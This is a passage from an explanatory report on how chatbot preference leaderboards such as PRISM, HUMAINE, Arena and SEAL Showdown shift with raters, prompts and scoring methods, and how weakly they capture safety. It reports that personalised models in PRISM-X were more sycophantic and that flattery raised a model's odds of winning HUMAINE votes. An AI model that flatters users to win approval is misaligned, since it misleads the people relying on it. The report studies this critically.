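The paper gives no confidence intervals for these shifts, but it shows how the ranking changes in smaller samples. All 1,246 people supplied 168 battles for each pair of models, while a random draw of 100 people supplied 14 and a draw of 50 supplied 7. In very small samples, almost any model could rank near the top.

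By a rough calculation, a middling model's average win rate in groups of these sizes has a standard error of about 5 percentage points for Asia, 4 for Africa and 2 for the United States. The top model, Cohere's command, won 71% of its battles on average, and the average across all models is 50%. If the models were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 2 points apart, so chance would typically move a model two or three places in the Asian ranking. The largest shift across 21 models and several small regions could well be seven places by chance alone. llama-7b's fall in Asia is therefore weak evidence of a regional difference.

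By the same calculation, the shifts in Africa and the United States each exceed three standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance. But the models are probably not evenly spaced. If several in the middle of the ranking have nearly the same score, as the movement there suggests, a change of one percentage point can move a model several places. The data are public, so researchers could determine whether chance explains the shifts by applying the shuffling test from GRASP to the region labels.

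The ranking also changed with the type of conversation. The small open model zephyr-7b did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. These rankings are based on about 56 battles per pair of models, far more than the African or Asian rankings, and the same people took part in every type of conversation.

The regional shifts could therefore also come from differences in what people asked about. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people from almost anywhere else. But the groups mostly talked about similar things. On average, gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity, religion and conversation type together explained only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt fell under a given topic.

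People disagreed about the same text. In 40 cases, at least two participants rated the same reply to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. Eight people greeted a model with "hello" and received the same offer of help, which they rated from 21 to 100. Some of that spread must come from differences in how people use the slider, since few people have strong views about a greeting.

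### Why GPT models did worse than on Chatbot Arena

The best-tested change in rankings in PRISM is the one between its own data and Chatbot Arena, the public voting website. Kirk and colleagues took the 14 models that appear in both datasets, drew 80 battles per pair of models from each, ranked the models and repeated this 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as zephyr-7b ranked significantly higher. The resampling treats battles as independent, but the average participant supplied about 30, so the confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

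PRISM and Arena differed in more than their raters. Arena visitors brought more coding and other practical tasks, whereas PRISM paid its participants and steered them towards values and controversial topics. PRISM also asked for short replies, which may have disadvantaged models that do better with longer ones. The comparison shows that a model's rank on one site may not carry over to another, but not how much of the change came from the raters.

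To look for causes, the researchers read battles between command and GPT-4, then tested their guesses on about 30,000 replies. The table gives the estimated effect of each feature on a reply's rating, holding the others constant.

| Feature of the reply | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| Numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Ends with a question mark | +2.6 |
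| Line breaks | −10.8 |
| Refusal | −9.0 |
| Names the model or its developer | −3.6 |
| Disclaimer such as having no opinions as an AI | −2.3 |

Lists nearly always contain line breaks, so a list would lower the rating by about 4 points overall, not counting the effect of its extra length. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a comparison of the traits that different groups of raters reward, found that structured formatting was common in arena data but much rarer in PRISM. A model that gains votes on the arena through neat formatting would have had less chance to benefit from it in PRISM.

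Together, the seven features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.06). But most of the variation in ratings is between people and between prompts, and a feature that barely predicts single ratings can still account for a difference between two models' average ratings if it appears much more often in one model's responses. The analysis does not show how much of the GPT models' deficit these features account for.

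The paper also reports that when at least one model refused, people chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that people dislike refusals, because if one of four models refuses, random choice would pick one of the others 75% of the time. The 9-point penalty in the table is better evidence.

### What PRISM can show about safety

A penalty for refusals matters to a safety ranking because refusing is sometimes the safe thing to do, though in PRISM it often wasn't. One participant asked how to get someone to like them romantically, and gave 6 out of 100 to each of two versions of Claude that declined to give advice about manipulating others. A rater concerned only with safety might have accepted those refusals, so a model that refuses too readily could do well on safety despite doing badly on preference.

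In the opening survey, participants rated the importance of safe replies at 80 out of 100 on average, compared with 89 for both helpfulness and factual accuracy. After each conversation, they rated their preferred model on safety, fluency and other qualities, and rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two ratings rose and fell together for most qualities, including fluency, but were much more weakly linked for safety, which suggests that a safer reply only modestly affected which model people chose.

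These safety ratings cannot be used to rank the models by safety, because participants rated the safety of only the model they had liked best, so a model's worst replies mostly went unrated. There was also little harm to find. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 162 of the 68,371 replies, although it may have missed some. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some people chose an offensive model because it was more interesting to talk to.

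Even the preference for harmless replies seems to depend on the setting. *Feedback Forensics* found that voters in general arena data hardly rewarded less harmful replies, unlike raters in PRISM and in a third dataset. A more cautious model could therefore gain from its caution in PRISM but not on the arena. The prompts also differed, so this doesn't prove that arena voters and PRISM raters value safety differently.

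PRISM may also understate how much people's values can change the ranking of models, because raters with opposing values cannot reorder two models that give the same answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the replies in PRISM were so alike that standard training methods struggled to learn some differences in values from people's choices.

### When one group chooses for everyone

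Rankings are usually used to choose a model, often for people who did not rate it. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with the census-matched samples. They drew panels of raters, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and calculated how the wider population and particular groups within it had rated that model. Some panels were random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

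Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the American sample, panels of men also tended to pick models that satisfied the population less than those picked by representative panels of the same size. For any target level of satisfaction, a representative panel was at least as likely to pick a model that met it.

Panels of White people appeared to do better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but they left non-White people worse off. White people made up most of the sample, so a model could raise the overall average while pleasing everyone else less. An evaluation that reports only the average would favor the White panels and hide the worse outcome for non-White people.

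No panel could have picked a model that satisfied everyone. In the American sample, people chose the best-liked model only 45% of the time when it was one of four options. Results for Britain were similar.

However, the groups were small, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of people's tastes from that of the subjects they raised. The researchers also didn't train new models on each panel's feedback, so it covers only the choice among existing models.

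### The same people two years later

The 21 models, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, date from 2023, so their ranking is not a guide to current models. Researchers now mostly use PRISM to train and test other systems. *MixDPO* (2026) uses it to train models on preferences that vary in strength, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models, which score replies during training, differed significantly in how they scored its contents. Although PRISM is a dataset about values, some of its preferences are for factual accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, takes its running example from a PRISM conversation in which one model named Jacob Zuma as the president of South Africa and the participant preferred GPT-4's correct answer, Cyril Ramaphosa.

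*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, to compare four new systems without knowing which was which. The base system was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers trained one variant on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another to adapt to each participant's own ratings. The last system received a written description of the participant instead of extra training. All four answered each opening prompt, so the choice of prompts could not favour one of them.

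| System | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on the individual's ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Base | 22.0% |
| Given a written description | 17.7% |

This order also held in ratings after longer conversations and in what people said they would pay. The advantage of the trained systems did not depend on the type of conversation. The top two systems were close, and the difference in how often people chose each one first narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The main results pool all 52 countries, so they do not show whether any region would have ordered the systems differently.

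The two trained systems also illustrate how preference can differ from safety. They were more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree) and more inclined to present themselves as a friend. People rated both traits higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. An evaluation that counted flattery or emotional dependence as harms could reverse part of this ranking with the same participants and conversations. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply also multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the analysis controlled for length, the last-placed system no longer ranked significantly below the base.

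Kirk and colleagues also asked whether an AI judge could replace these participants. They had GPT-4o simulate each one, using that person's demographics and written values. When GPT-4o ranked the systems after reading the real conversations, its overall scores for the four correlated with the human scores at 0.99, although it swapped the top two. But its rankings of individual conversations had an average tau of only 0.22 with the participant's own. People's ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed much better, at 0.57. A high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only four systems, and a simulator that predicts individuals this poorly may not reproduce the differences between groups of people that would cause a rank reversal.

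## HUMAINE: age, ethnicity and party in a 28-model ranking

PRISM had too few raters in most regions to tell a real shift in the ranking from chance. HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, the company that supplied PRISM's raters, has roughly 2,000 comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses these comparisons to rank 28 models and check whether the groups ranked them alike. HUMAINE mainly measures preference, as PRISM does, but one of its five questions is about trust, ethics and safety.

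### How participants compared the models

The team paid 23,404 people £9 an hour to take part and grouped them by age, ethnicity and politics.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Asian, Hispanic | White, Black, Asian, Other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

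Participants chose their own topic, and each message they typed went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or declared a tie on task performance; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; trust, ethics and safety; and, finally, overall. Sending both models the same messages kept the two conversations comparable, although a follow-up to one model's reply might not fit the other's.

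Within each group separately, the study used TrueSkill, a rating system devised for online games, to choose the pairs of models whose outcome was hardest to predict. The team used GPT-4o mini to detect low-effort messages and removed anyone who collected three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants. The study did not ensure that young and old people asked about the same subjects, so, as in PRISM, a difference between groups could come from their prompts rather than their tastes.

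### From votes to a ranking for each group

Petrova and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups. For a given rater, model A's lead over model B is

lead = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

A model's skill is the same for every rater. Its adjustments are three numbers added together, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three on the same scale as the effect of one. If the lead is η, the chances of each outcome are

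P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The tie term ν has one value for each of the five questions. Two equally strong models tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a ν of about 0.22 and a tie rate of 65% to about 3.7. Without ties, the model's formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 0.5 gives the stronger model 73% of the wins.

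Suppose A's skill is 0.10 higher than B's, but the youngest raters' adjustments are −0.15 for A and +0.15 for B, and the oldest raters' adjustments are the reverse. A's lead is then −0.07 among the youngest raters and +0.27 among the oldest. If 10% of contests are ties, A would win 42% and lose 48% against B among the youngest raters, but win 57% and lose 33% among the oldest.

With 28 models and 22 groups, the researchers had 616 adjustments to estimate for each question. Had they estimated each one separately, chance would have made the groups look more different than they are. They instead used partial pooling, which pulls every adjustment towards zero unless there is good evidence for a larger one. The pull is weaker for a characteristic such as age or politics if its groups disagree consistently about many models, and stronger if they mostly agree. The starting assumption is that adjustments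 are small, typically enough to turn an even contest into one of 52 to 48. Pooling makes false reversals less likely, but it can also hide real ones, because a group with little evidence of its own gets nearly the same ranking as everyone else.

The last step is post-stratification, which reweights the groups to match their share of the population:

population strength = skill + (weighted average of the age adjustments + the same for ethnicity + the same for politics) / √3

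The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, a survey of attitudes to AI, cites census estimates that 29% of American adults are 18 to 34, 33% are 35 to 54 and 38% are 55 or older. With those weights, and no adjustment for the middle group, A's lead in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.115. A ranks first for the population, though the youngest raters would still rank B first. Each model's published score is its expected total from one match against each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so the maximum is 27.

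Reweighting corrects only for the characteristics that go into it. The Sentience Institute surveyed one sample from Prolific and one from the polling company Ipsos, and their answers differed significantly on 82% of items even in weighted tests. The Prolific sample saw less risk from AI. People who worry less about AI may also judge its answers more leniently, and weighting by age, ethnicity and party would not remove that leniency.

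Adding up three adjustments also assumes that age changes a rater's preferences by the same amount whatever their ethnicity or party. In DICES, combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more than either alone. Petrova and colleagues checked the assumption only for tie rates. It held well for age and party in the United States, where interactions between the two accounted for 7% of the variation between subgroups. For party and ethnicity in Britain, interactions accounted for 50%, though one of those subgroups had only 26 observations. The assumption is still untested for which models raters prefer.

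### How far the ranking moved with age

Google's gemini-2.5-pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat-v3-0324 came second, followed by Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 and xAI's grok-4 and grok-3, whose intervals overlap closely. Many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral-medium, the paper's main example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth. Gemini-2.5-pro did better with older raters than with younger ones, and it ranked first among older raters in both countries.

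If a group's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, the average distance would be about 9.3 places, so 2.8 is a moderate shift. Much of it probably occurred among models with overlapping intervals, though the paper does not report how much. A later version of the leaderboard gives a rough idea of how closely the models are spaced. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, in 27th place, would win 43% of its contests with GPT-5.2 Chat, in 11th, which is only 7 percentage points from even despite the 16-place gap. That board had 54 models, about twice as many as the paper's ranking, so neighbours in the paper would be about twice as far apart. A shift of 2.8 places in the middle of the ranking would then correspond to only two or three percentage points.

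By a similar calculation, a model's raw win rate within one group has a standard error of about 4 points. Partial pooling removes much of this noise, but less of it for age. The age groups appeared to disagree more, so the statistical model shrank their adjustments less, which left more noise in them. The gap between 2.8 places for age and 1.3 for ethnicity may therefore overstate the real difference.

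Age probably matters, because magistral-medium fell and gemini-2.5-pro rose among older raters in both countries. These two models are also the best candidates for a real reversal, since a clear gap separated gemini from the third-placed model in the overall ranking. Petrova and colleagues could test for one by counting how often magistral leads among young Americans while gemini leads among older ones in the simulations that produced the 95.6% figure. Even if the reversal held in nearly every simulation, it would be a reversal in preference rankings, not safety rankings.

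Raters aged 55 and over also declared ties on the overall winner more often than the youngest raters did (12.5% compared with 9.7%). More frequent ties narrow the gaps between models but don't change their order.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, estimates that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of the differences in how people judge, such as whether they decide on one quality or on all of them. But small differences between individuals add up across a group, and they can move a model several places when neighbouring models are nearly even. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three or four places higher in Britain.

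### What a tie on safety means

Raters declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when asked for the overall winner, so only about 8,400 of roughly 24,000 comparisons produced a safety preference. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced the first leaderboard, suggests that the leading models may have become about equally safe, or that the question did not apply to many conversations. Petrova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

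Models still differ in safety when a test is designed to find differences. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had an AI judge score them. Experts agreed with the judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed. Scores spanned 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harmful behaviour, which includes subtle effects such as undermining a user's own learning, and 15.9 for being helpful. DeepSeek V3 ranked last in Zhang's experiment with harmful requests but second in HUMAINE, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

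Such differences had little chance to appear in HUMAINE's conversations. Prolific asked participants to discuss something relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life, and 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts made up about a third. Health was the most common subject at 12.9%, but nearly half of the health conversations were about wellness, such as fitness plans and nutrition, according to a Prolific researcher's TechRadar article, *AI's biggest blind spot isn't politics, it's your health*.

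Serious failures would also be too rare to affect the votes much. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 200 ordinary conversations and another in 1 of every 1,000. Each model appeared in about 1,700 conversations, so the first would fail about nine times and the second about twice. Each would receive about 600 votes for or against it on trust, ethics and safety. Even if raters caught every dangerous answer, the first model's seven extra failures would hardly change its share of those votes.

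Raters would not catch every unsafe reply. People usually ask a chatbot about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer, so two confident replies may look equally safe to them. Raters could choose only model A, model B or a tie, so a tie can mean that both models were safe, that safety never came up or that the rater couldn't tell. Adding "not applicable" and "can't tell" as options would separate these meanings.

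Comparing tie rates by subject would also help. Ties should be about as common in conversations about health or law as in those about sports if the models had become equally safe, but less common in the health and law conversations if ties occur because ordinary subjects rarely raise safety. Prolific has some evidence for the second pattern, since raters who favoured one model on trust but chose the other as overall winner were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

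Raters chose a winner in the other 35% of comparisons, which also needs explaining. If they always declared a tie when safety was irrelevant, and otherwise did so as rarely as when choosing the overall winner, safety would have been relevant in 39% of conversations. That is hard to believe when the conversations were about topics like recipes and football. One possible explanation is that the question covers reliability and transparency as well as ethics and safety. A model could therefore win by citing its sources, even if it was just as likely as its rival to give harmful advice. The question grew out of a pilot in which 514 Americans used models for everyday tasks such as planning meals and choosing gifts. The pilot's rating scales included consistency, transparency and bias, but none was specifically about dangerous advice.

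Raters may also have given the trust vote to whichever model they liked better. Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five answers, which suggests that people mostly recorded one general impression. Models would then win trust votes for whatever makes people prefer them, including qualities that can make a model less safe. When Prolific held the strength of the models constant, the more flattering model had somewhat better odds of winning (an odds ratio of 1.12 for each standard deviation of flattery), while better-calibrated confidence slightly lowered the odds. An AI judge measured both qualities.

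However, the trust ranking doesn't fully match the overall one. Magistral-medium came third overall but 12th on trust, ethics and safety. Some raters evidently preferred a model overall without trusting it more, but their votes don't show whether they had noticed anything unsafe.

### No published safety ranking by group

Petrova and colleagues do not rank the models on trust, ethics and safety by demographic group in the paper or its appendices, and neither do Prolific's articles about the leaderboard. The interactive leaderboard lets visitors compare models by question and by demographic group. The closest thing to a published result is a remark in Tom's Guide's article on the first leaderboard, *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*, that all demographic groups placed Grok-3 above Gemini on trust, ethics and safety.

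Such agreement is weak evidence that the groups see safety alike. With so many ties, there is little evidence for any group's adjustments, so partial pooling shrinks them and the groups inherit nearly the same ranking. Even the overall leader on this question was uncertain. Prolific's announcement put Grok-3 narrowly first and advised caution, while the paper, with one more model and about 12% more comparisons, has gemini-2.5-pro first on every question. (The paper's discussion contradicts this for communication style, where it has DeepSeek's model first.)

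*Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing*, a later VentureBeat article, reports that the model ranked first on trust, ethics and safety "69% of the time across demographic subgroups", up from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither figure can be a share of the 22 groups, because 15 groups would be 68% and 16 would be 73%, while three would be 14% and four would be 18%. The figures look more like the leaderboard's usual probability that a model is the best. If so, 69% is the estimated probability that Gemini 3 Pro ranks first, not the share of people who trust it.

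Anyone could produce the missing rankings from the votes that Prolific has released, which other researchers have already used to re-rank the models with different aggregation rules. The files cover 42 models and give each rater's age, ethnicity, party and country. But in the data behind the paper, each model had only about 46 to 66 votes per group on trust, ethics and safety, excluding ties, so its share of those votes has a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points. The gap between two models would have to change by roughly 25 to 30 points from one group to another to be distinguishable from chance. Merging the American and British groups of the same age would lower this to about 20 points, still far more than the differences in overall preference. Failing to find a reversal would therefore be only weak evidence that the groups rank the models alike.

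The files also have no participant identifier, so an analyst cannot adjust for people who voted more than once. Nobody outside Prolific can have a second group of raters judge the same answers, because the company keeps the conversations private to prevent developers from training on them.

### The leaderboard in 2026

By July 2026 HUMAINE had grown to 54 models, and Google's models held the top three places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had entered in fourth place in June, when Gemini-2.5-pro, which ranked first in the paper, was about fifth. A new model starts with around 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank.

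The trust, ethics and safety question still separates the models less than the other questions do, and most contests on it are close to even. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, Terra, Luna and Sol, ranked 19th, 33rd and 34th on it. Yet when an AI judge analysed their conversations, all three placed in the top five for the trustworthiness of their statements, and Terra was rated the best of all 54 models at matching its confidence to its knowledge. AI and public ratings of trust can evidently differ considerably, although these two measures are not identical because the human raters were also asked about ethics and safety.

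Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with conversations designed to raise safety issues, such as requests for advice where mistakes have serious consequences. Prolific's *Leaderboards* page now lists a separate Alignment Leaderboard, which uses 904 scenarios to put models under pressure on matters such as honesty and safety, and a health leaderboard, for which practising clinicians check the models' advice. Either could supply what HUMAINE lacks if Prolific published the results by rater group.

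Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. On its *Human data framework* page, it warns AI developers against letting a few people in one office decide what counts as safe, and Sinha (2025), in *Product Updates*, writes that leading AI labs needed the company's experts to evaluate their models. Prolific also names Google, whose models lead the ranking, as a customer. Participants did not know which models they were judging, so these ties give little reason to doubt the votes, but they give a better reason to look closely at how the company presents the group differences. The paper concludes that a single leaderboard is insufficient, whereas Prolific said in its first announcement that the differences had not fundamentally changed the top of the ranking.

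## Public voting sites with different users and different winners

Prolific recruited and paid HUMAINE's raters, but the best-known chatbot rankings come from sites where volunteers vote between two anonymous answers. Three of these sites had different leaders in the second half of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, in July. GPT-5 Chat led SEAL Showdown, run by the data company Scale AI, in September, with Claude Opus 4.1 second. Mistral Medium 3.1 led compar:IA, run by the French government, in November.

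All three sites measure preference, not safety. Their different winners don't show that a change of raters reorders models, because the sites have very different voters but also differ in which models they list, what people ask and how they turn votes into scores. On Showdown, a scoring choice alone moved one model eleven places.

### Who votes, and for what

Anyone can vote on Arena, which had collected over 3.5 million votes by July 2026 (MUFG, *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings*, 2026). Arena releases votes without demographic details, so the language of the prompt is the only clue to who cast them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,109 votes from mid-2025 in the four most common languages. Of these votes, 71% were in English and the rest were in Polish, Russian or Chinese.

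Showdown's voters are contributors to Outlier, a platform where Scale pays people to produce training data for AI. They can use leading models for free in a chat app that occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better. Voting is optional and unpaid, a Scale product manager told Bloomberg in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that 32% of users are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Scale contrasts them with the hobbyists on other sites, but they are hardly typical of the public either, since 89% have been to university and their median age is 31.

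The French Ministry of Culture runs the voting site compar:IA with the government's digital directorate. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Voters need no account and get no payment or badges. Many come through schools and universities, and science and education are the most common subjects.

| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | compar:IA |
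|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anonymous visitors | Scale contributors with verified identities | Anonymous visitors, many in education |
| Languages | Mostly English | 65% English, 9% Spanish, 4% Japanese | 89% French, 9% English |
| Reward | Free use of the models | Free use of the models | Free use of the models |
| Corrections to the scores | Style, position on screen, developer of earlier replies | Length, formatting, loading time, whether the model was already in the conversation | None described |

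All three sites fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Arena added terms to its formula to correct for position and developer in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). In those chats, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the earlier replies.

### Different winners from different lists

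The three winners were not all ranked on every site. Arena's July ranking came out before GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August. Showdown listed no Mistral models, so it did not rank Mistral Medium 3.1.

Models that appear on more than one site allow a fairer comparison. In July, Arena ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and OpenAI's o3 fourth. Claude Opus 4 was already receiving votes but was not in the top five. On Showdown in September, Claude Opus 4 scored 1,066, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,060 and o3 1,025. Gemini ranked above o3 on both sites, but Claude Opus 4 ranked below o3 on Arena and above it on Showdown.

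The 41-point gap between Claude Opus 4 and o3 on Showdown is larger than the margins of error. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, Claude Opus 4 would win about 56% of their contests. It still ranked above o3 without Scale AI's style corrections. However, o3 often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists, and correcting for formatting alone tied the two for fifth place. MUFG lists Arena's order without scores, so the gap there may also have been small. The preference between the two models plausibly reverses from one site to the other, but the sites' voters do not necessarily have opposite preferences.

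By 20 November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had joined Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Chat in first place on Showdown. Arena's top five on 23 July 2026 were Claude Fable 5, three versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Three Google models ranked above Claude Fable 5 on HUMAINE that summer, but no Google model was in Arena's top five.

The leading scores on Arena are very close. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave the best model from Anthropic 1,503 points, from xAI 1,495, from Google 1,494 and from OpenAI 1,481. A price comparison by Arena, from September 2026 or later, lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,506, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,505, Muse Spark 1.2 at 1,500 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,493. Claude Fable 5 would therefore beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 52% of contests. With gaps this narrow, a small change in the voters, the prompts or the formula can change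 the leader. compar:IA recalculates its ranking every week, so its leader can also change quickly.

### The same votes, scored two ways

Voters like long answers. On Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival (a token is a word or part of one) won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Style control is an attempt to separate this taste from the quality of the content. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

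log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + effect of the difference in length + effect of the difference in formatting + effect of the difference in loading time

The computer estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and A's extra length adds 0.50 to that figure. A's strength is then 0.09 lower than B's, so A ranks below B despite winning more votes. If their answers had the same length and style, A would be expected to win about 48% of the contests.

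Scale has published rankings from the same votes with and without style control. As on Arena, a model's rank depends only on how many models are clearly better than it, so several models can share a rank.

| Model | September 2025, without | September 2025, with | November 2025, without | November 2025, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 5 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
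| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| o3 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 11 |

In September, style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Seven of the 78 pairs among the 13 listed models changed order, and all seven included a Gemini model, because Gemini models gave the longest answers. By November the list had 22 models, and the same correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from joint first to 12th, a bigger move than Magistral-medium's eight-place drop between young and older Britons in HUMAINE.

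The ranking without style control shows which answers people chose, while the ranking with it estimates which they would have chosen if the answers had been equal in length, formatting and speed. Neither is simply the right one. A longer answer may be better because it contains more, in which case the correction removes some real quality. Oddly, voters preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the formula could explain the pattern.

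Two sites could publish different winners even if their voters were identical. The comparison between PRISM and Chatbot Arena also could not isolate the effect of the raters.

### Same name, different model

The name "GPT-5" covers several models. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* update of November 2025, GPT-5 Chat, which answers without extended reasoning, shared first place. The reasoning model GPT-5 came 14th at low effort, 19th at medium effort and 21st at high effort. Someone who compared "GPT-5" on two sites without checking the version could therefore find a difference of twenty places and wrongly attribute it to the voters.

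Scale also checked whether GPT-5, a reasoning model, had ranked low because Scale's votes interrupt real conversations. It asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 still lost most of its contests with 11 of 12 opponents, winning only 26% against Claude Opus 4.1, so the setting alone does not explain its low rank.

Rankings also depend on the subject of the prompts. On Showdown, GPT-5 Chat tied for first on non-coding prompts but came fourth on coding ones, while DeepSeek R1 rose from 17th to sixth. Part of DeepSeek R1's rise may be due to the smaller number of coding votes. Coding made up only about 12% of prompts, and fewer votes widen the margins of error, so fewer models count as clearly better than a given model and its rank improves. GPT-5 Chat's fall is stronger evidence because it happened despite this effect. A site with more programmers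 could rank the two models differently even if its voters had the same tastes as Showdown's.

### Showdown's results by continent, language and age

Comparing groups of voters within one site avoids many of these problems, since the models and the formula stay the same. Scale verifies its contributors' details, and Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, reported some early results:

- ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first place on the other continents. In Africa and Oceania, Gemini tied with them.
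- ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50 and tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30. Among users over 50, all three tied.
- Gemini did better with non-English users than with English users.

Gu gives no scores and no result by education, although the site offers that breakdown. The ties are also hard to interpret, because Showdown's ranking method produces more of them in small groups. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users, at 9% and 2%, and people aged 55 and over are the smallest age group, at 7%. Gemini tied for first in these groups, where wide margins of error alone could explain the ties.

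ChatGPT's lead in Europe is harder to explain this way. Europe has fewer users than Asia or North America, so its margins of error should be wider, yet ChatGPT was clearly ahead only there. The age result has some outside support, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters in HUMAINE. But as in HUMAINE, the groups may have voted differently just because they asked about different things.

### A French winner on a French site

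Patriotic voting is unlikely to explain why a French government website ranks a French company's model first, because voters learn the models' names only after they vote. Mistral's Magistral-medium also did well with British and American raters, coming third in HUMAINE.

Mistral's model may have won because it writes better French. Language models are often trained on very little French. Termignon and colleagues cite Llama 2, whose training text was 0.16% French. A model trained on more French could rank higher with French speakers than with English speakers even if both groups had the same tastes.

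Some models may also have ranked higher for reasons unrelated to French, such as the questions students ask or the lack of a correction for style. The site publishes its data, so researchers could re-rank the models with style control, or separately for English conversations. If Mistral Medium 3.1 led in French but not in English, language would become the more likely explanation, although the users and their questions would still differ between the two languages.

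Termignon and colleagues warn that their ranking depends on the prompts, the user population and who chooses to take part, and they call the positions indicative rather than definitive. They present the ranking as a tool for exploration and education, not as a formal benchmark. Compar:IA's result is therefore reasonable evidence of what its visitors liked, but weak evidence of what French people in general would prefer.

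### A lottery instead of a ranking

Since Bradley-Terry scores hide divisions among voters, two proposals from 2026 replace the usual ranking with something that takes division into account.

The first is the maximal lottery, an old idea from the theory of voting that Khalaf and colleagues apply to language models. Instead of ranking the models, it assigns each one a probability of being chosen. The probabilities are set so that no rival would beat the randomly chosen model more than half the time. In one of their examples, English and Spanish speakers compare three models:

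| Contest | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% prefer 1 | 80% prefer 1 |
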